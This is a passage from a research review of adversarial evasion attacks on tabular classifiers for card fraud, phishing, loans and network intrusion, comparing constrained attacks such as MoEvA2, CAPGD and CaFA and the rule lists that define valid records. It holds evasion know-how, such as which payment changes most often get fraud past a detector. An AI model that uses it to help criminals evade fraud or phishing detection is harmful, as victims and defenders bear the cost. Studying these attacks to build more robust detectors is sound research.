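The data came from a payment processor and included about 34 million online payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. The model used about 250 computed columns and caught 58% of the fraud while flagging 1% of legitimate payments. A random search with 500 tries per payment succeeded on about 20% to 80% of the attacked payments, depending on the cost limit. The success rate jumped twice, first when the limit allowed a new card number and again when it allowed a completely different card. A greedy search, which tries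 every possible change and keeps the best, did better at nearly every limit.

These fraudsters could not change the aggregates directly, but the model was still vulnerable. Adversarial training on such attacks prevented a performance loss of about 30% under moderate attacks and kept the model from falling to the level of guessing under the strongest ones. It reduced performance on unaltered payments by 4–7%.

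### Attacks on a phishing page and on its columns

*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) compares attacks on a web page with attacks on the columns computed from it, using the same detectors. It distinguishes three points of attack. Any phisher can edit the page. An attacker inside the detection system could alter the columns during preprocessing, where consistency checks still apply. One with deeper access could alter them after the last check, just before they reach the model. If a page's address has 40 characters, the first insider could change the recorded length to 20, and the second could change it to 0.

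They built 18 detectors, one for each combination of two page collections (δphish and Zenodo), three learning algorithms and three sets of columns (the 35 about the address, the 22 about the page, and all 57). They repeated everything 50 times with different random samples to test whether small losses were more than chance.

Apruzzese and colleagues' standard phisher knows nothing about the detector except some of the columns it probably uses. The phisher can't query the detector and never finds out whether an edit helped. The researchers consider this realistic because phishing is cheap and most attempts fail. In an earlier study, attackers needed more than 24 hours of constant queries to crack a detector that ran on the user's own computer.

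Blind edits to both the address and the page reduced the accuracy of five of the six detectors that read all 57 columns, but the size of the loss varied widely. On δphish, the share of phishing pages caught by logistic regression fell from 86% to 36%, while for the random forest and the neural network it fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. On Zenodo, the random forest's loss was too small to distinguish from chance ($p = 0.22$), and the neural network's was small but statistically significant ($p = 0.002$).

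Some edits helped the defender. A random forest that used only addresses caught 56% of the original δphish pages and about 84% of the altered ones, because the phisher's guesses made the addresses look more suspicious.

The δphish detectors that read only the page's content give the clearest comparison between the two kinds of attack. They missed every phishing page when the attacker altered the columns just before the model read them. When the attacker edited the page itself, the random forest's detection rate fell by about 10%. A tester with only the first result would have judged the random forest useless. Part of the gap comes from the size of the changes, since an attacker who writes directly to the columns can choose values that no edit to a page would produce.

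But attacks on the columns were not always stronger than edits to the page. On Zenodo, the neural network resisted column changes made during preprocessing better than page edits by a phisher who knew how the detector computed some columns. The two attacks had similar effects on some of the δphish random forests. Changing columns can therefore be a fair substitute for changing pages if someone has worked out how the page edits would affect the columns.

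Apruzzese and colleagues also defend the older studies that altered columns directly. They argue that an attacker with write access to the detector doesn't need a page that matches the columns, and so can use even impossible rows. This is correct, and someone who has taken over a computer with a built-in phishing detector might have such access. But this defense assumes a much more powerful attacker, who could often change the detector's verdict instead. Apruzzese and colleagues call such an attacker very unlikely in phishing.

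### What phishers have been seen to do

There is little evidence on whether criminals use anything like PGD. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which it passed to human experts.

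The vast majority of these pages were simply unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues looked closely at a small number of the others and found evasion techniques that had been known for decades. (The companion website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.)

This sample can't rule out more sophisticated attacks, because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A successful gradient attack might produce a page that the detector accepts with high confidence, and no expert would then review it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this near the end of their conference talk, where they ask again whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies their claim that real attackers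 don't compute gradients to another field, network intrusion detection. It cites the claim as a reason to doubt that gradient attacks are practical there, but adds no new observations of attackers.

Better evidence that some laboratory attacks are unrealistic comes from the systems around the models. Facebook's spam detection, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe as a second case, has several layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep learning model at the bottom. The system also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which layer made the decision. MoEvA2 and HopSkipJump need many answers from the model for each record, and a spammer who sent that many test messages would probably be blocked early.

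The number of queries is still a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers rarely count this kind of effort. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included people's time.

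### What realistic tests cost

Researchers who work with columns can reply that these tests take a lot of work and are hard to repeat. Editing a phishing page requires both its address and its code, and few public datasets keep both. Phishing sites disappear within days or weeks, so nobody can collect the missing part later. *SpacePhish* also required a program to recompute the columns after every edit. The Feedzai data are confidential, and simulating changes in the time of a payment made the attacks take four times as long. A full test is impossible for the Lending Club loans because nobody can resubmit those applications.

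Results are also hard to compare across domains, and even within one. Kireev and colleagues and Melo and colleagues both studied card fraud and both judged a new card to be the most expensive change. But Kireev and colleagues price it at 200 times a change of device, while Melo and colleagues price a completely different card at about 16 times a change of network address. Both sets of prices are rough estimates, and Melo and colleagues call theirs illustrative. A success rate at $30 in one study can't be compared with one at a cost of 65 in the other. Domain constraints are at least the same for everyone who uses the same dataset.

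Shared tests make phishing detectors comparable, but only against the edits that the tests' designers thought of. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026), for example, tested a new detector on the altered pages from *SpacePhish* and reported that the detector stayed robust overall, with a measurable loss on δphish.

Attackers may find other edits, and they may not have to choose among them blindly. The attacks in *Raze to the Ground* (2023) also change a page's HTML code, but they query the detector and are designed to need few queries. In *Adversarial attacks on phishing webpage detectors via heuristic search techniques*, Lo Re, Morana and Rizzo also edit the page itself, using search methods to choose the edits, whereas the phisher in *SpacePhish* guessed. The random forest that the blind edits left unharmed on Zenodo has therefore been tested against only one list of edits, made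 by someone who could not see the results.

Some edits that fool a phishing detector may also put off the victim, which would make them useless to a phisher. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues studied how users perceive such pages. Testing this requires human participants. A loan or payment model would need a different check, such as having an experienced underwriter or fraud analyst read the altered records.

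## Does the fall in success measure the model or the attack?

A valid success rate of zero can come from a robust model or from a weak attack. MoEvA2 and CAA succeeded where PGD and C-PGD had failed, which suggests that the earlier attacks were weak. But MoEvA2 and CAA differ from PGD in how they search as well as in obeying the rules, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. A cleaner experiment would run one attack against one model and change only how the attack handles the rules.

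### One network under four protocols

Zeng and colleagues designed FraudBench around that experiment. On each of four datasets, they trained a neural network with two hidden layers and attacked it with CAPGD. The attack took ten steps and could change each column by at most 0.1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for numerical columns. They repeated everything with three random seeds, so their counts are averages. Within each seed, every protocol used the same trained network.

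- Protocol A runs the attack without any rules.
- Protocol B takes the records from A and discards the invalid ones.
- Protocol C1 repairs the record after every step of the attack, so that the next step starts from the repaired version.
- Protocol C2 makes the same repairs and also freezes the columns that the attacker cannot change.

A valid flip is an altered record that passes every rule and gets a different prediction from the original.

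| Dataset | Measure | No attack | A | B | C1 | C2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LCLD | valid flips | – | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| LCLD | PR-AUC | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | valid flips | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | PR-AUC | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Sparkov | valid flips | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Sparkov | PR-AUC | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |

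On the loan data, the repair in C1 mainly recalculates the instalment after each step from the current loan amount, rate and term. This raised the share of valid records from 0.1% to 77.6% and the number of valid flips from 3.7 to 2,071.0. The network had not changed, so the earlier count of 3.7 measured the attack rather than the network. Filtering found about 0.13% as many valid flips as C2 later produced.

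Of the flips under C1, 73.2% were valid, so the total was about $2{,}071 / 0.732 \approx 2{,}829$. C2 produced 2,832.3 flips, all valid. Obeying all the rules therefore had almost no effect on the number of flips. The roughly 758 invalid C1 flips probably broke rules that the repair did not cover, such as the rule that open accounts cannot outnumber total accounts. With the credit history frozen, the attack could no longer break that rule, and it fooled the network just as often by changing other columns.

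The cost relative to the unconstrained attack is less certain. Zeng and colleagues give the share of valid flips under A as 0.1%, rounded, so the total could be anywhere from about 2,500 to 7,400. The PR-AUC of 0.105 under A, C1 and C2 doesn't settle it either, because the measure had nowhere left to fall. For a share $\pi$ of defaults, the lowest possible PR-AUC is

$$1 + \frac{(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)}{\pi}$$

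or about 0.107 when $\pi$ is 20%. (The small difference from 0.105 may come from how the curve was drawn.) All three attacks ranked nearly every defaulter as safer than nearly every borrower who repaid, so PR-AUC cannot show which was the strongest.

The budgets are also slightly mismatched. In the published algorithm, C1 and C2 check the budget before repairing the record, so the recalculated instalment can end up more than 0.1 from its original value. This affects one of 188 columns and is unlikely to explain a more than 700-fold difference.

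The 2,832.3 counts flips in either direction, so it may include good borrowers whom the attack made look risky and can't be read as the number of defaulters who could have obtained a loan. The test set is 2% of the data, or about 26,800 loans, and only about 5,400 of them are defaults. The network was also weak before the attack, with a PR-AUC of 0.308, not far above the 0.20 that random guessing would give. A model that barely separates the classes probably gives many loans scores close to the threshold, where a small change in the input can flip the prediction.

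CCFD, the control dataset, has no rules, so A and B should give identical results, and they did. It is a weak control, though, because the attack flipped no predictions on it and its test set contains only about ten frauds.

### Frozen columns and frozen categories

On IEEE-CIS, limiting which columns the attacker could change reduced the damage far more than enforcing the rules did. With the rules enforced (C1), PR-AUC was 0.079, almost as low as without them, and about 198 predictions flipped, 93.7 of them validly. Freezing the columns outside the attacker's control cut the flips to 4.3 and returned PR-AUC nearly to its level without an attack.

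Zeng and colleagues explain the contrast with the loan data by whether the attacker can change the columns that the model relies on. To a first approximation, an attack that may change each column by $\epsilon$ can move the model's score $s$ by at most

$$\epsilon \sum_{i \in M} \left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

where $M$ is the set of mutable features. Suppose that the derivatives add up to 20 over the frozen columns and 0.5 over the mutable ones. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, freezing cuts the largest possible shift from 2.05 to 0.05. A borrower can influence the loan amount, stated income, purpose and term, and the loan network evidently depends on such columns. Many of the 392 columns in IEEE-CIS are internal features that a fraudster cannot edit.

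On this reading, the fall from 93.7 to 4.3 reflects both the model and which columns the attacker can change. A study that lets the attacker change any column can overstate the threat even if every record it counts is valid. Only 33 of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed considered which columns an attacker can change.

But the budget also kept the attack from changing columns that a fraudster can change. To restore the one-hot encoding, the repair sets the largest value in each group to 1 and the others to 0. A change of 0.1 is too small to give a different category the largest value, so the repair always turns a Visa payment back into a Visa payment. The same holds for the product code and every other categorical column.

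Changing a category may be the easiest way to get past the model. Kireev and colleagues disguised about 45% of their IEEE-CIS payments by changing at most the email domain and the device. They used different models and prepared the data differently, so their figure does not apply to FraudBench. But it suggests that the 4.3 may be low because the attack behind it could not make the changes that a fraudster would try first.

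The same applies to Sparkov, where encoding turns 11 columns into 75. The unconstrained attack reduced PR-AUC to 0.005, but restoring the categories after each step raised it to 0.440. Most of the damage must have come from payments that belonged partly to one category and partly to another. The network's weakness to such mixtures poses no threat, but its resistance to real changes of category has not been tested.

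The IEEE-CIS count under C1 may be too low for another reason. Only 45.3% of the repaired records were valid, probably because the repair left negative counts and amounts in place. An attack that also set those values to zero might have produced more than 93.7 valid flips.

Zeng and colleagues did not run CAA or MoEvA2, and they leave broader comparison with both to future work. The low counts under C2 come from a ten-step gradient attack, so they are lower bounds. MoEvA2 needed a long search to break the CTU-13 botnet detector, so a low count after a short search is weak evidence that a model is safe.

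### Filtering also changes which model looks safest

CAPGD needs gradients, so it cannot attack decision trees directly. To compare types of model, Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that make the model do worse. They ran it against the neural network, XGBoost (a model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees) and an ensemble that averages the predictions of the network, XGBoost and logistic regression. The table gives PR-AUC first without filtering, then with it.

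| Dataset | Network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 → 0.432 | 0.037 → 0.548 | 0.063 → 0.516 |
| LCLD | 0.121 → 0.305 | 0.179 → 0.360 | 0.139 → 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 → 0.625 | 0.109 → 0.678 | 0.074 → 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, filtering completely reverses the models' robustness ranking. The network looks most robust under the raw attack and least robust after filtering. On LCLD, the ensemble overtakes XGBoost, but by only 0.007. A bank using such a test to choose a model would pick a different one depending on the protocol.

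But the filtered ranking is a poor guide to robustness. On all three datasets, the network's filtered score is within 0.003 of its clean score, measured without an attack. Zeng and colleagues write that filtering removes invalid records before the evaluation, but on IEEE-CIS no record altered by CAPGD was valid, and the filtered score of 0.433 is identical to the clean score. The calculation must have used the original payments in place of the invalid ones. Filtered PR-AUC therefore mostly measures how well a model ranks unaltered payments. XGBoost may come first on IEEE-CIS simply because it is the best fraud detector there.

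Neither ranking shows which model best withstands valid attacks, because Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack only under A and B. Silva and colleagues' discount for implausible records has a similar weakness, because it also adjusts the score after the attack has finished searching.

A partial test with HopSkipJump shows that results can depend heavily on the choice of attack, even without rules. On CCFD, XGBoost had a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump. Part of that gap could come from HopSkipJump making larger changes to the inputs, since Zeng and colleagues do not say whether they held it to the distance budget of 0.1. On LCLD the two attacks gave nearly the same result, 0.179 and 0.185, although the HopSkipJump figure comes from a single seed.

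Changing the network also had a large effect. Under C2, adversarial training raised PR-AUC on the loan data from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the ordinary network's score with no attack. The gains were smaller on IEEE-CIS (0.412 to 0.453) and Sparkov (0.501 to 0.577). A second defence, which clips values more than three standard deviations from the mean, gave no reliable benefit and was unlikely to stop changes of a tenth of a standard deviation. The adversarially trained network was trained on examples from CAPGD and then tested against CAPGD, so the loan result would be better evidence of a safer model if a different kind of attack had confirmed it.

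### Extra rules as a defence

If rules make an attack fail, a defender might try to add more of them. In their 2021 framework, Simonetto and colleagues did this by computing new columns from pairs of existing ones. For columns $x_1$ and $x_2$ with training averages $a_1$ and $a_2$, the new column is

$$x_{\text{new}} = [x_1 \ge a_1] \oplus [x_2 \ge a_2]$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", so the column is 1 if exactly one of the two values reaches its average and 0 otherwise. The new rule requires the column to match this definition. Suppose the average loan is 15,000 and the average income is 75,000. An applicant who earns 50,000 and asks for 10,000 is below both averages, so the column is 0. If an attack raises the income to 80,000, it must also change the column to 1.

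Simonetto and colleagues paired only the most important mutable features, retrained the models with the extra columns, and told the attacker about the new rules. The table gives MoEvA2's valid success rate and, for comparison, the rate after adversarial retraining on MoEvA2's successful records.

| Dataset | Model | No defence | Retraining | Extra rules | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
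| CTU-13 | network | 100% | 0.8% | 0% | – |
| LCLD | network | 97.48% | 82.00% | 80.43% | about 77% |
| LCLD | forest | 41.51% | 3.90% | 19.73% | 0.77% |
| URL | forest | 31.89% | 22.14% | 20.99% | 15.94% |
| Malware | forest | 39.30% | 37.69% | 28.52% | 28.98% |
| CTU-13 | forest | 5.41% | 4.67% | 6.63% | 4.67% |

The new rules would not hinder a real attacker, even though they cut the attack's success on the botnet network from 100% to 0%. In the loan example, the defender's software computes the extra column from the loan and the income, so a borrower who states a higher income changes that column automatically and cannot break the rule. The rule only hinders an algorithm that edits the row directly and has to change the income and the extra column separately.

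The new columns may also be an obstacle because changes to them count toward the distance limit. By the formula in the paper, Simonetto and colleagues would have paired 19 columns in CTU-13, giving 171 new ones. Each original column belongs to 18 pairs, so moving only one past its average changes 18 new columns from 0 to 1 or back. These changes alone amount to a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.24$, which exceeds the limit of 4.0. In general, moving $k$ of $m$ paired columns past their averages changes $k(m-k)$ new columns, which is at least $m-1$ unless $k$ is 0 or $m$.

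The distance is defined over the whole record, which implies that it counts the new columns. If so, the attack could not move any of the 19 most useful columns past its average without moving all 19. On LCLD the formula gives five paired columns, and moving one alone past its average would change the record by a distance of 2, when the limit was 0.2. Someone running a botnet faces no such limit on the new, made-up columns.

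Other results also suggest that the defence hinders the search. C-PGD's success on the loan network fell from 9.85% to zero, as one would expect when the new columns have no useful gradient. MoEvA2 needed about 100 generations to reach 84% success against defended loan networks, compared with only 12 against the original. With the extra rules, it still found valid records for every loan and misclassified records for 93.33% of loans, but it found records that were both valid and misclassified for only 80.43%.

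Some of the protection could still be real, because a network that reads the extra columns has a different decision boundary. Let $h$ be the retrained network and $e(x)$ the extra columns computed from the original record $x$. The lender deploys

$$H(x) = h(x, e(x))$$

A fair test would attack $H$ by changing only the original columns, recompute $e(x)$ for every candidate and measure distance only on the original columns. MoEvA2 could do this because it needs only the model's scores. If its success on CTU-13 stayed near zero, the defence would have made the model more robust, whereas a return to 100% would mean the defence had only made the original test harder for the attack. Simonetto and colleagues did not run this test.

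### When different attacks agree

Two attacks from 2025 add evidence that the fall in success is often due to the attack's search. Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud, in *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees* (2025), show that unconstrained attacks need not be replaced. Their algorithm, TCGE, applies as much of an existing attack's proposed change as the rules allow. They combined it with attacks that have access to the model's internals and attacks that do not, in four domains, and it outperformed an attack designed for constrained tables. As in FraudBench, the unconstrained attack already found a useful direction but lacked a way to keep the record valid.

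Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, look for the smallest change that fools the model and satisfies every rule. C-PGD gives all the penalties the same weight, which causes trouble when hundreds of them conflict. The new attack gives each rule $j$ its own weight $\lambda_j$ and adjusts it during the search. If $v_j$ is the amount by which the record breaks the rule, each round ends with

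$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \lambda_j + \rho_j v_j$$

where $\rho_j$ controls how quickly the weight grows. A rule that stays broken by 0.2 with $\rho_j = 1$ gains 0.2 in weight per round, until repairing it matters more to the attack than anything else. Weights on satisfied rules can fall again. The requirement to fool the model has a weight of its own that works in the same way.

Nishad and colleagues compared this attack (CAP in the table) with PGD and MoEvA2, limiting changes to a Euclidean distance of 0.4. The short runs had 300 iterations, with a population of 64 for MoEvA2. The long runs had 625 iterations, with a population of 640. The IDS dataset contains network traffic, and IoMT contains traffic from medical devices. SWaT contains sensor readings from a water treatment plant, and WADI contains readings from a water distribution network.

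| Dataset | PGD, short | MoEvA2, short | CAP, short | MoEvA2, long | CAP, long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LCLD | 0.0% | 19.4% | 45.2% | 69.4% | 56.6% |
| IDS | 2.2% | 63.4% | 83.8% | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| IoMT | 12.6% | 95.2% | 97.8% | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| SWaT | 32.8% | 89.0% | 91.2% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| WADI | 1.0% | 3.8% | 25.6% | 28.0% | 28.8% |

On the loan data, the attack that looks stronger changes with the length of the run, so neither attack's success rate can yet be a property of the model. The other datasets are more informative. On WADI, MoEvA2 succeeded on 3.8% of records and CAP on 25.6% in the short runs, but they reached 28.0% and 28.8% in the long runs. MoEvA2 evolves a population and CAP follows gradients, so they are unlikely to fail on about the same number of records by chance. The true valid success rate for that model, rules and budget may be close to 28%.

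Nishad and colleagues also tried adding one fixed change to every record. On loans it worked for only 2.90% of unseen records, and here the instalment formula is probably a real barrier. Cutting a loan by 500 at 1% a month requires an instalment 16.61 lower if the term is 36 months, but 11.12 lower if it is 60. No single change can be right for both. The records in this experiment were normal ones that the model had classified correctly, so a success means a false alarm and does not help a borrower who will default. (Their loan model caught only about 7% of bad loans without any attack, so few defaulters would have needed one.)

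*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports an attack that fools a network about as often as PGD but breaks the rules far less. Its summed squared violations were about a tenth of the next-best attack's. This is consistent with the idea that obeying the rules barely reduces an attack's success. But a record that breaks a rule even slightly is invalid, so the reported rate doesn't measure how often valid records fool the network.

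A newer attack makes some apparently robust models look weak. The attack in *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) learns from the data which columns depend on which others, and when it changes one column, it adjusts the dependent columns too. On CTU-13, the VIME network kept a robust accuracy of 94.9% under CAPGD and 87.6% under MoEvA2, but only 14.5% under the new attack. The robust accuracy of STG, which had resisted earlier attacks better than most networks, fell to 14.8% on the phishing data. Zhou and colleagues judge validity by a learned measure of plausibility, so some of the records their attack produces may break the written rules.

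The same experiments give the best evidence that some models are robust. TabTransformer and STG kept 95.3% accuracy on CTU-13 under all seven attacks, even when each column could move by half its range. Under the new attack, the accuracy of the five CTU-13 networks ranged from 10.6% to 95.3%. *TabularBench*, which used CAA throughout, found a range from 0% to 95.3%. Only the network differed within each comparison, so the spread must come from the networks themselves or from how well the attack works on each one. The second explanation is less likely for TabTransformer and STG because all seven attacks gave the same result.

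The answer is less clear for the malware data. Without any defence, all five networks in *TabularBench* kept at least 93% robust accuracy under CAA, and Zhou and colleagues' attack reduced this only to between 85.4% and 94.1%. The networks may be robust, or the searches may be too short for data with 24,222 columns.

### Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

The WADI result suggests a simple test. Testers could run at least two very different constraint-aware attacks, plot valid success against search length, and continue until the curves flatten. If the curves flatten at the same level, that level probably measures the model's vulnerability. If they are still rising or far apart, as on the loan data, the result measures the strength of the attacks.

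Another way is to measure how often an attack finds weaknesses that are known to exist. A tester could collect the records on which a strong attack has found a valid success, run the weaker attack on the same records and count how many times it succeeds. In FraudBench, filtering produced 3.7 valid flips where at least 2,832 were possible, a rate of at most about 0.13%. An attack with that rate would be expected to succeed on fewer than one of 500 records even if all 500 were vulnerable, so a result of zero is almost no evidence that the model is robust.

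The most useful experiment on the card data would repeat C2 with CAA and MoEvA2, allow complete changes of category, and count only frauds whose prediction changes to legitimate. If valid flips on IEEE-CIS stayed near 4.3, the frozen-column explanation would be much stronger.

For small networks, a solver could replace the search. FraudBench's networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network consists of linear pieces, so a solver like Gurobi can represent it exactly with one yes-or-no variable per unit. It can also handle the instalment formula if the interest rate is fixed and each term is solved separately. The instalment is then a constant multiple of the loan, such as 0.033214 times the loan at 1% a month over 36 months.

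Simonetto and colleagues gave Gurobi the rules and the budget, but not the network. If Gurobi also had the network, it could search for a valid record within the budget that the network misclassifies, and either return one or prove that none exists. The search time can grow very quickly with the number of units in the network, so some records might remain undecided.

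## Are the enforced rules the right ones?

Even if a solver proved that no valid record fools a network, the proof would hold only for the rules that someone gave the solver. Every violation rate and every valid success rate depends on such a list. Let $A(T)$ be the set of records that satisfy all the rules in a list $T$. If a second list $T'$ contains all of $T$ and some further rules, then

$$A(T') \subseteq A(T), \quad \text{so} \quad v^*(T') \le v^*(T)$$

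where $v^*$ is again the valid success rate of a perfect constraint-aware attack. When a rule is missing, impossible records pass the check and count as successes, so the model looks more vulnerable than it is. A false rule, meaning one that some real records break, excludes records that an attacker could use, and the model looks safer than it is.

Ben-Tov and colleagues used a program to learn rules from phishing data. It found coarse rules, for instance that an address cannot contain more digits than characters, but missed subtler ones about the links on a page. Some links are empty and others lead to other sites, and the share of each kind limits the shares of the rest. Because the program missed these limits, some altered records passed every learned rule even though nobody could build a web page to match them.

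The program that Sheatsley and colleagues used learned a false rule about network connections. Under this rule, when connections to a service fail during TCP's opening exchange, they must be spread over many machines. The rule held in the training data because nearly all such failures came from attackers probing a network to see which services it offered. But TCP allows a client to fail repeatedly to reach the same service on one machine, and a test with this rule would discard a record of that traffic as impossible.

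### Rules that experts write

Experts know formulas, such as the one for loan instalments, that a program may never find in the data, but their lists of rules still have gaps. Nobody outside the company can write rules for the blended columns of the CCFD card data, so Zeng and colleagues have none to check and count every altered payment as valid. This 100% validity rate doesn't show whether a real payment could have produced the altered values.

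Expert lists contain false rules too. The boundaries for the LCLD loans come from the training data, so an applicant who earned a dollar more than anyone in it would count as impossible. Ben-Tov and colleagues judge learned rules for a bank's marketing data against four "golden" rules that Daniel Deutch and Nave Frost had written earlier. One golden rule requires every student to be single and no older than 35. 99.8% of records comply, but a 40-year-old student is a possible client. Other golden rules are safer because they follow from how the bank kept its records. For example, if nobody contacted a client in the previous campaign, the outcome of that campaign must be "unknown".

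### Valiant's algorithm

Sheatsley and colleagues learned their rules with an algorithm by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. The algorithm starts with every rule that fits a chosen form and deletes any that a training record breaks. It needs only genuine records, which helps because datasets rarely include impossible ones.

The algorithm can recover the rules of the toy example, in which SSH needs TCP, NTP needs UDP and DNS can use either. Each candidate rule has the form "the protocol is in this set, or the service is in that set". Each set must contain at least one value and leave out at least one. There are two such sets of protocols and six of services, so there are 12 candidate rules.

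| Training record | Rules left |
| --- | --- |
| (start) | 12 |
| SSH over TCP | 9 |
| DNS over TCP | 7 |
| DNS over UDP | 4 |
| NTP over UDP | 2 |

The first record eliminates the rule "the protocol is UDP or the service is DNS", among others, because the record satisfies neither half. Two rules survive, and together they are exactly right. "The protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP" forbids SSH over UDP, and "the protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS" forbids NTP over TCP.

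The result depends on complete training data. Without the record of DNS over UDP, the rule "the protocol is TCP or the service is NTP" would also fit the data, and it would reject most DNS queries, which travel over UDP.

### Soundness and completeness

A rule list is sound if every record it accepts is possible, and complete if it accepts every possible record. Missing rules make a list unsound, and false rules make it incomplete.

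Valiant's algorithm trades one against the other through a setting, $k$, that limits how many values a set in a rule may contain. Sheatsley and colleagues prove that with the highest setting, the surviving rules accept only the training records. Such a list is sound but useless for new data. They chose $k = 1$, which makes the list accept as many records as possible, to give the attacker the most freedom.

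Even in the toy example, setting $k = 1$ leaves only six candidate rules, and the four training records eliminate all of them, so the list would accept SSH over UDP. But higher values of $k$ quickly become impractical. For ten columns with six possible values each, there are about 60 million candidate rules with $k = 1$ and about $8 \times 10^{17}$ with no limit.

To test for false rules, Sheatsley's team learned rules from the training data alone and applied them to genuine test records. Of the 22,544 test connections, 401 broke at least one of 5,874 rules, and 14 test websites broke at least one of 2,143. The figures of 1.7% and 0.45% quoted earlier are therefore the shares of genuine records that the rules wrongly reject.

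The share of false rules was larger. When the researchers learned rules from the full datasets, only 5,330 network rules and 1,995 phishing rules remained. If both runs started from the same candidates, genuine test records had disproved about 9% of the network rules and 7% of the phishing rules. Few genuine records break these false rules, but an attack produces unusual records, which may break them more often. Even so, false rules are unlikely to explain most of the violations, which the researchers found in up to 82% of PGD's records.

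This test can't reveal missing rules, since an empty list would reject nothing and score a perfect 0%. To look for missing rules, Sheatsley and colleagues checked whether the network list contained rules that experts already knew. It contained the two they describe: a refused connection carries no data, and a packet with the same source and destination never gets a reply. Two rules are a small sample, and the researchers had not yet compared the list with the protocols' specifications.

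### Rules from database research

CaFA, the attack that Ben-Tov and colleagues built, learns rules of a different form, called denial constraints. Each is a set of comparisons between two records that cannot all be true at once:

$$\neg\,(p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge \dots \wedge p_m), \qquad p_j:\; x_i \diamond x'_i, \quad \diamond \in \{=, \neq, <, >, \le, \ge\}$$

Here $x$ is the record being checked and $x'$ a record from the training data. In the case of loans, one such rule might be that no loan can be smaller than another with the same rate and term and yet have a higher instalment. Take the altered loan of 9,500 with the old instalment of 332.14. A training loan of 9,600 on the same terms has an instalment of 318.86, so the pair breaks the rule. If the altered instalment were 316 instead of the correct 315.54, only a training loan between 9,500 and about 9,514 could expose it. Rules of this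 kind approximate a formula only as closely as the training data allows. (The loan rule is an illustration, since CaFA's tests used other data.)

A program called FastADC finds the rules and tolerates a violation rate of up to 1%, whereas Valiant's algorithm would delete a good rule because of a single corrupt record. Such records occur in the phishing data, where the shares of empty and external links add up to more than 100% for 0.1% of websites. CaFA then ranks the rules, favouring short ones that the data supports well, and keeps the best.

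Ben-Tov's team measured completeness as the share of genuine test records that a list accepts. For soundness, they randomly changed a value in each accepted record so that it broke a golden rule, then counted how often the learned list rejected it. The table gives the figures for the bank data.

| Rules | Number of rules | Genuine records accepted | Planted errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
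| Valiant, $k = 1$ | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

They used the list of 5,000 for the attacks because it had the best balance of the two measures. It rejects nearly 12% of genuine clients, and the equivalent list for the Adult income data rejects about 15%. The 75.1% also slightly overstates how well the list works, because some of the planted "errors" are people who could exist, such as the 40-year-old student.

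### How CaFA attacks, and what it found

CaFA first runs TabPGD, a version of PGD for tables. TabPGD scales each step to the column's range, rounds whole-number columns, and switches a categorical column outright to the category that the gradients have favoured most so far. It may change the value in an ordered column by at most a thirtieth of that column's range. CaFA then repeats the attack, each time freezing the column that contributed least, so that it changes few columns.

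If the result still breaks a learned rule, a solver called Z3 repairs it. CaFA lets Z3 change as few columns as possible, and never more than half, to find values that satisfy every rule. Like Gurobi in the earlier experiments on PGD's records, Z3 works without access to the model. But it has less to repair, because TabPGD's records already have the right types and differ from the originals in only a few columns.

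Besides the 10,000 websites, the tests used 45,000 bank clients, classified by whether they would buy a service, and 32,500 people from the Adult data, by whether their income exceeded a threshold. The table gives valid success rates against an ordinary neural network under the learned denial constraints.

| Dataset | PGD | PGD, then solver | C-PGD | MoEvA2 | CaFA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
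| Phishing | 0.3% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 43.5% | 58.5% |
| Bank | 4.9% | 14.1% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 27.3% |
| Adult | 3.5% | 8.5% | 25.4% | 20.5% | 32.4% |

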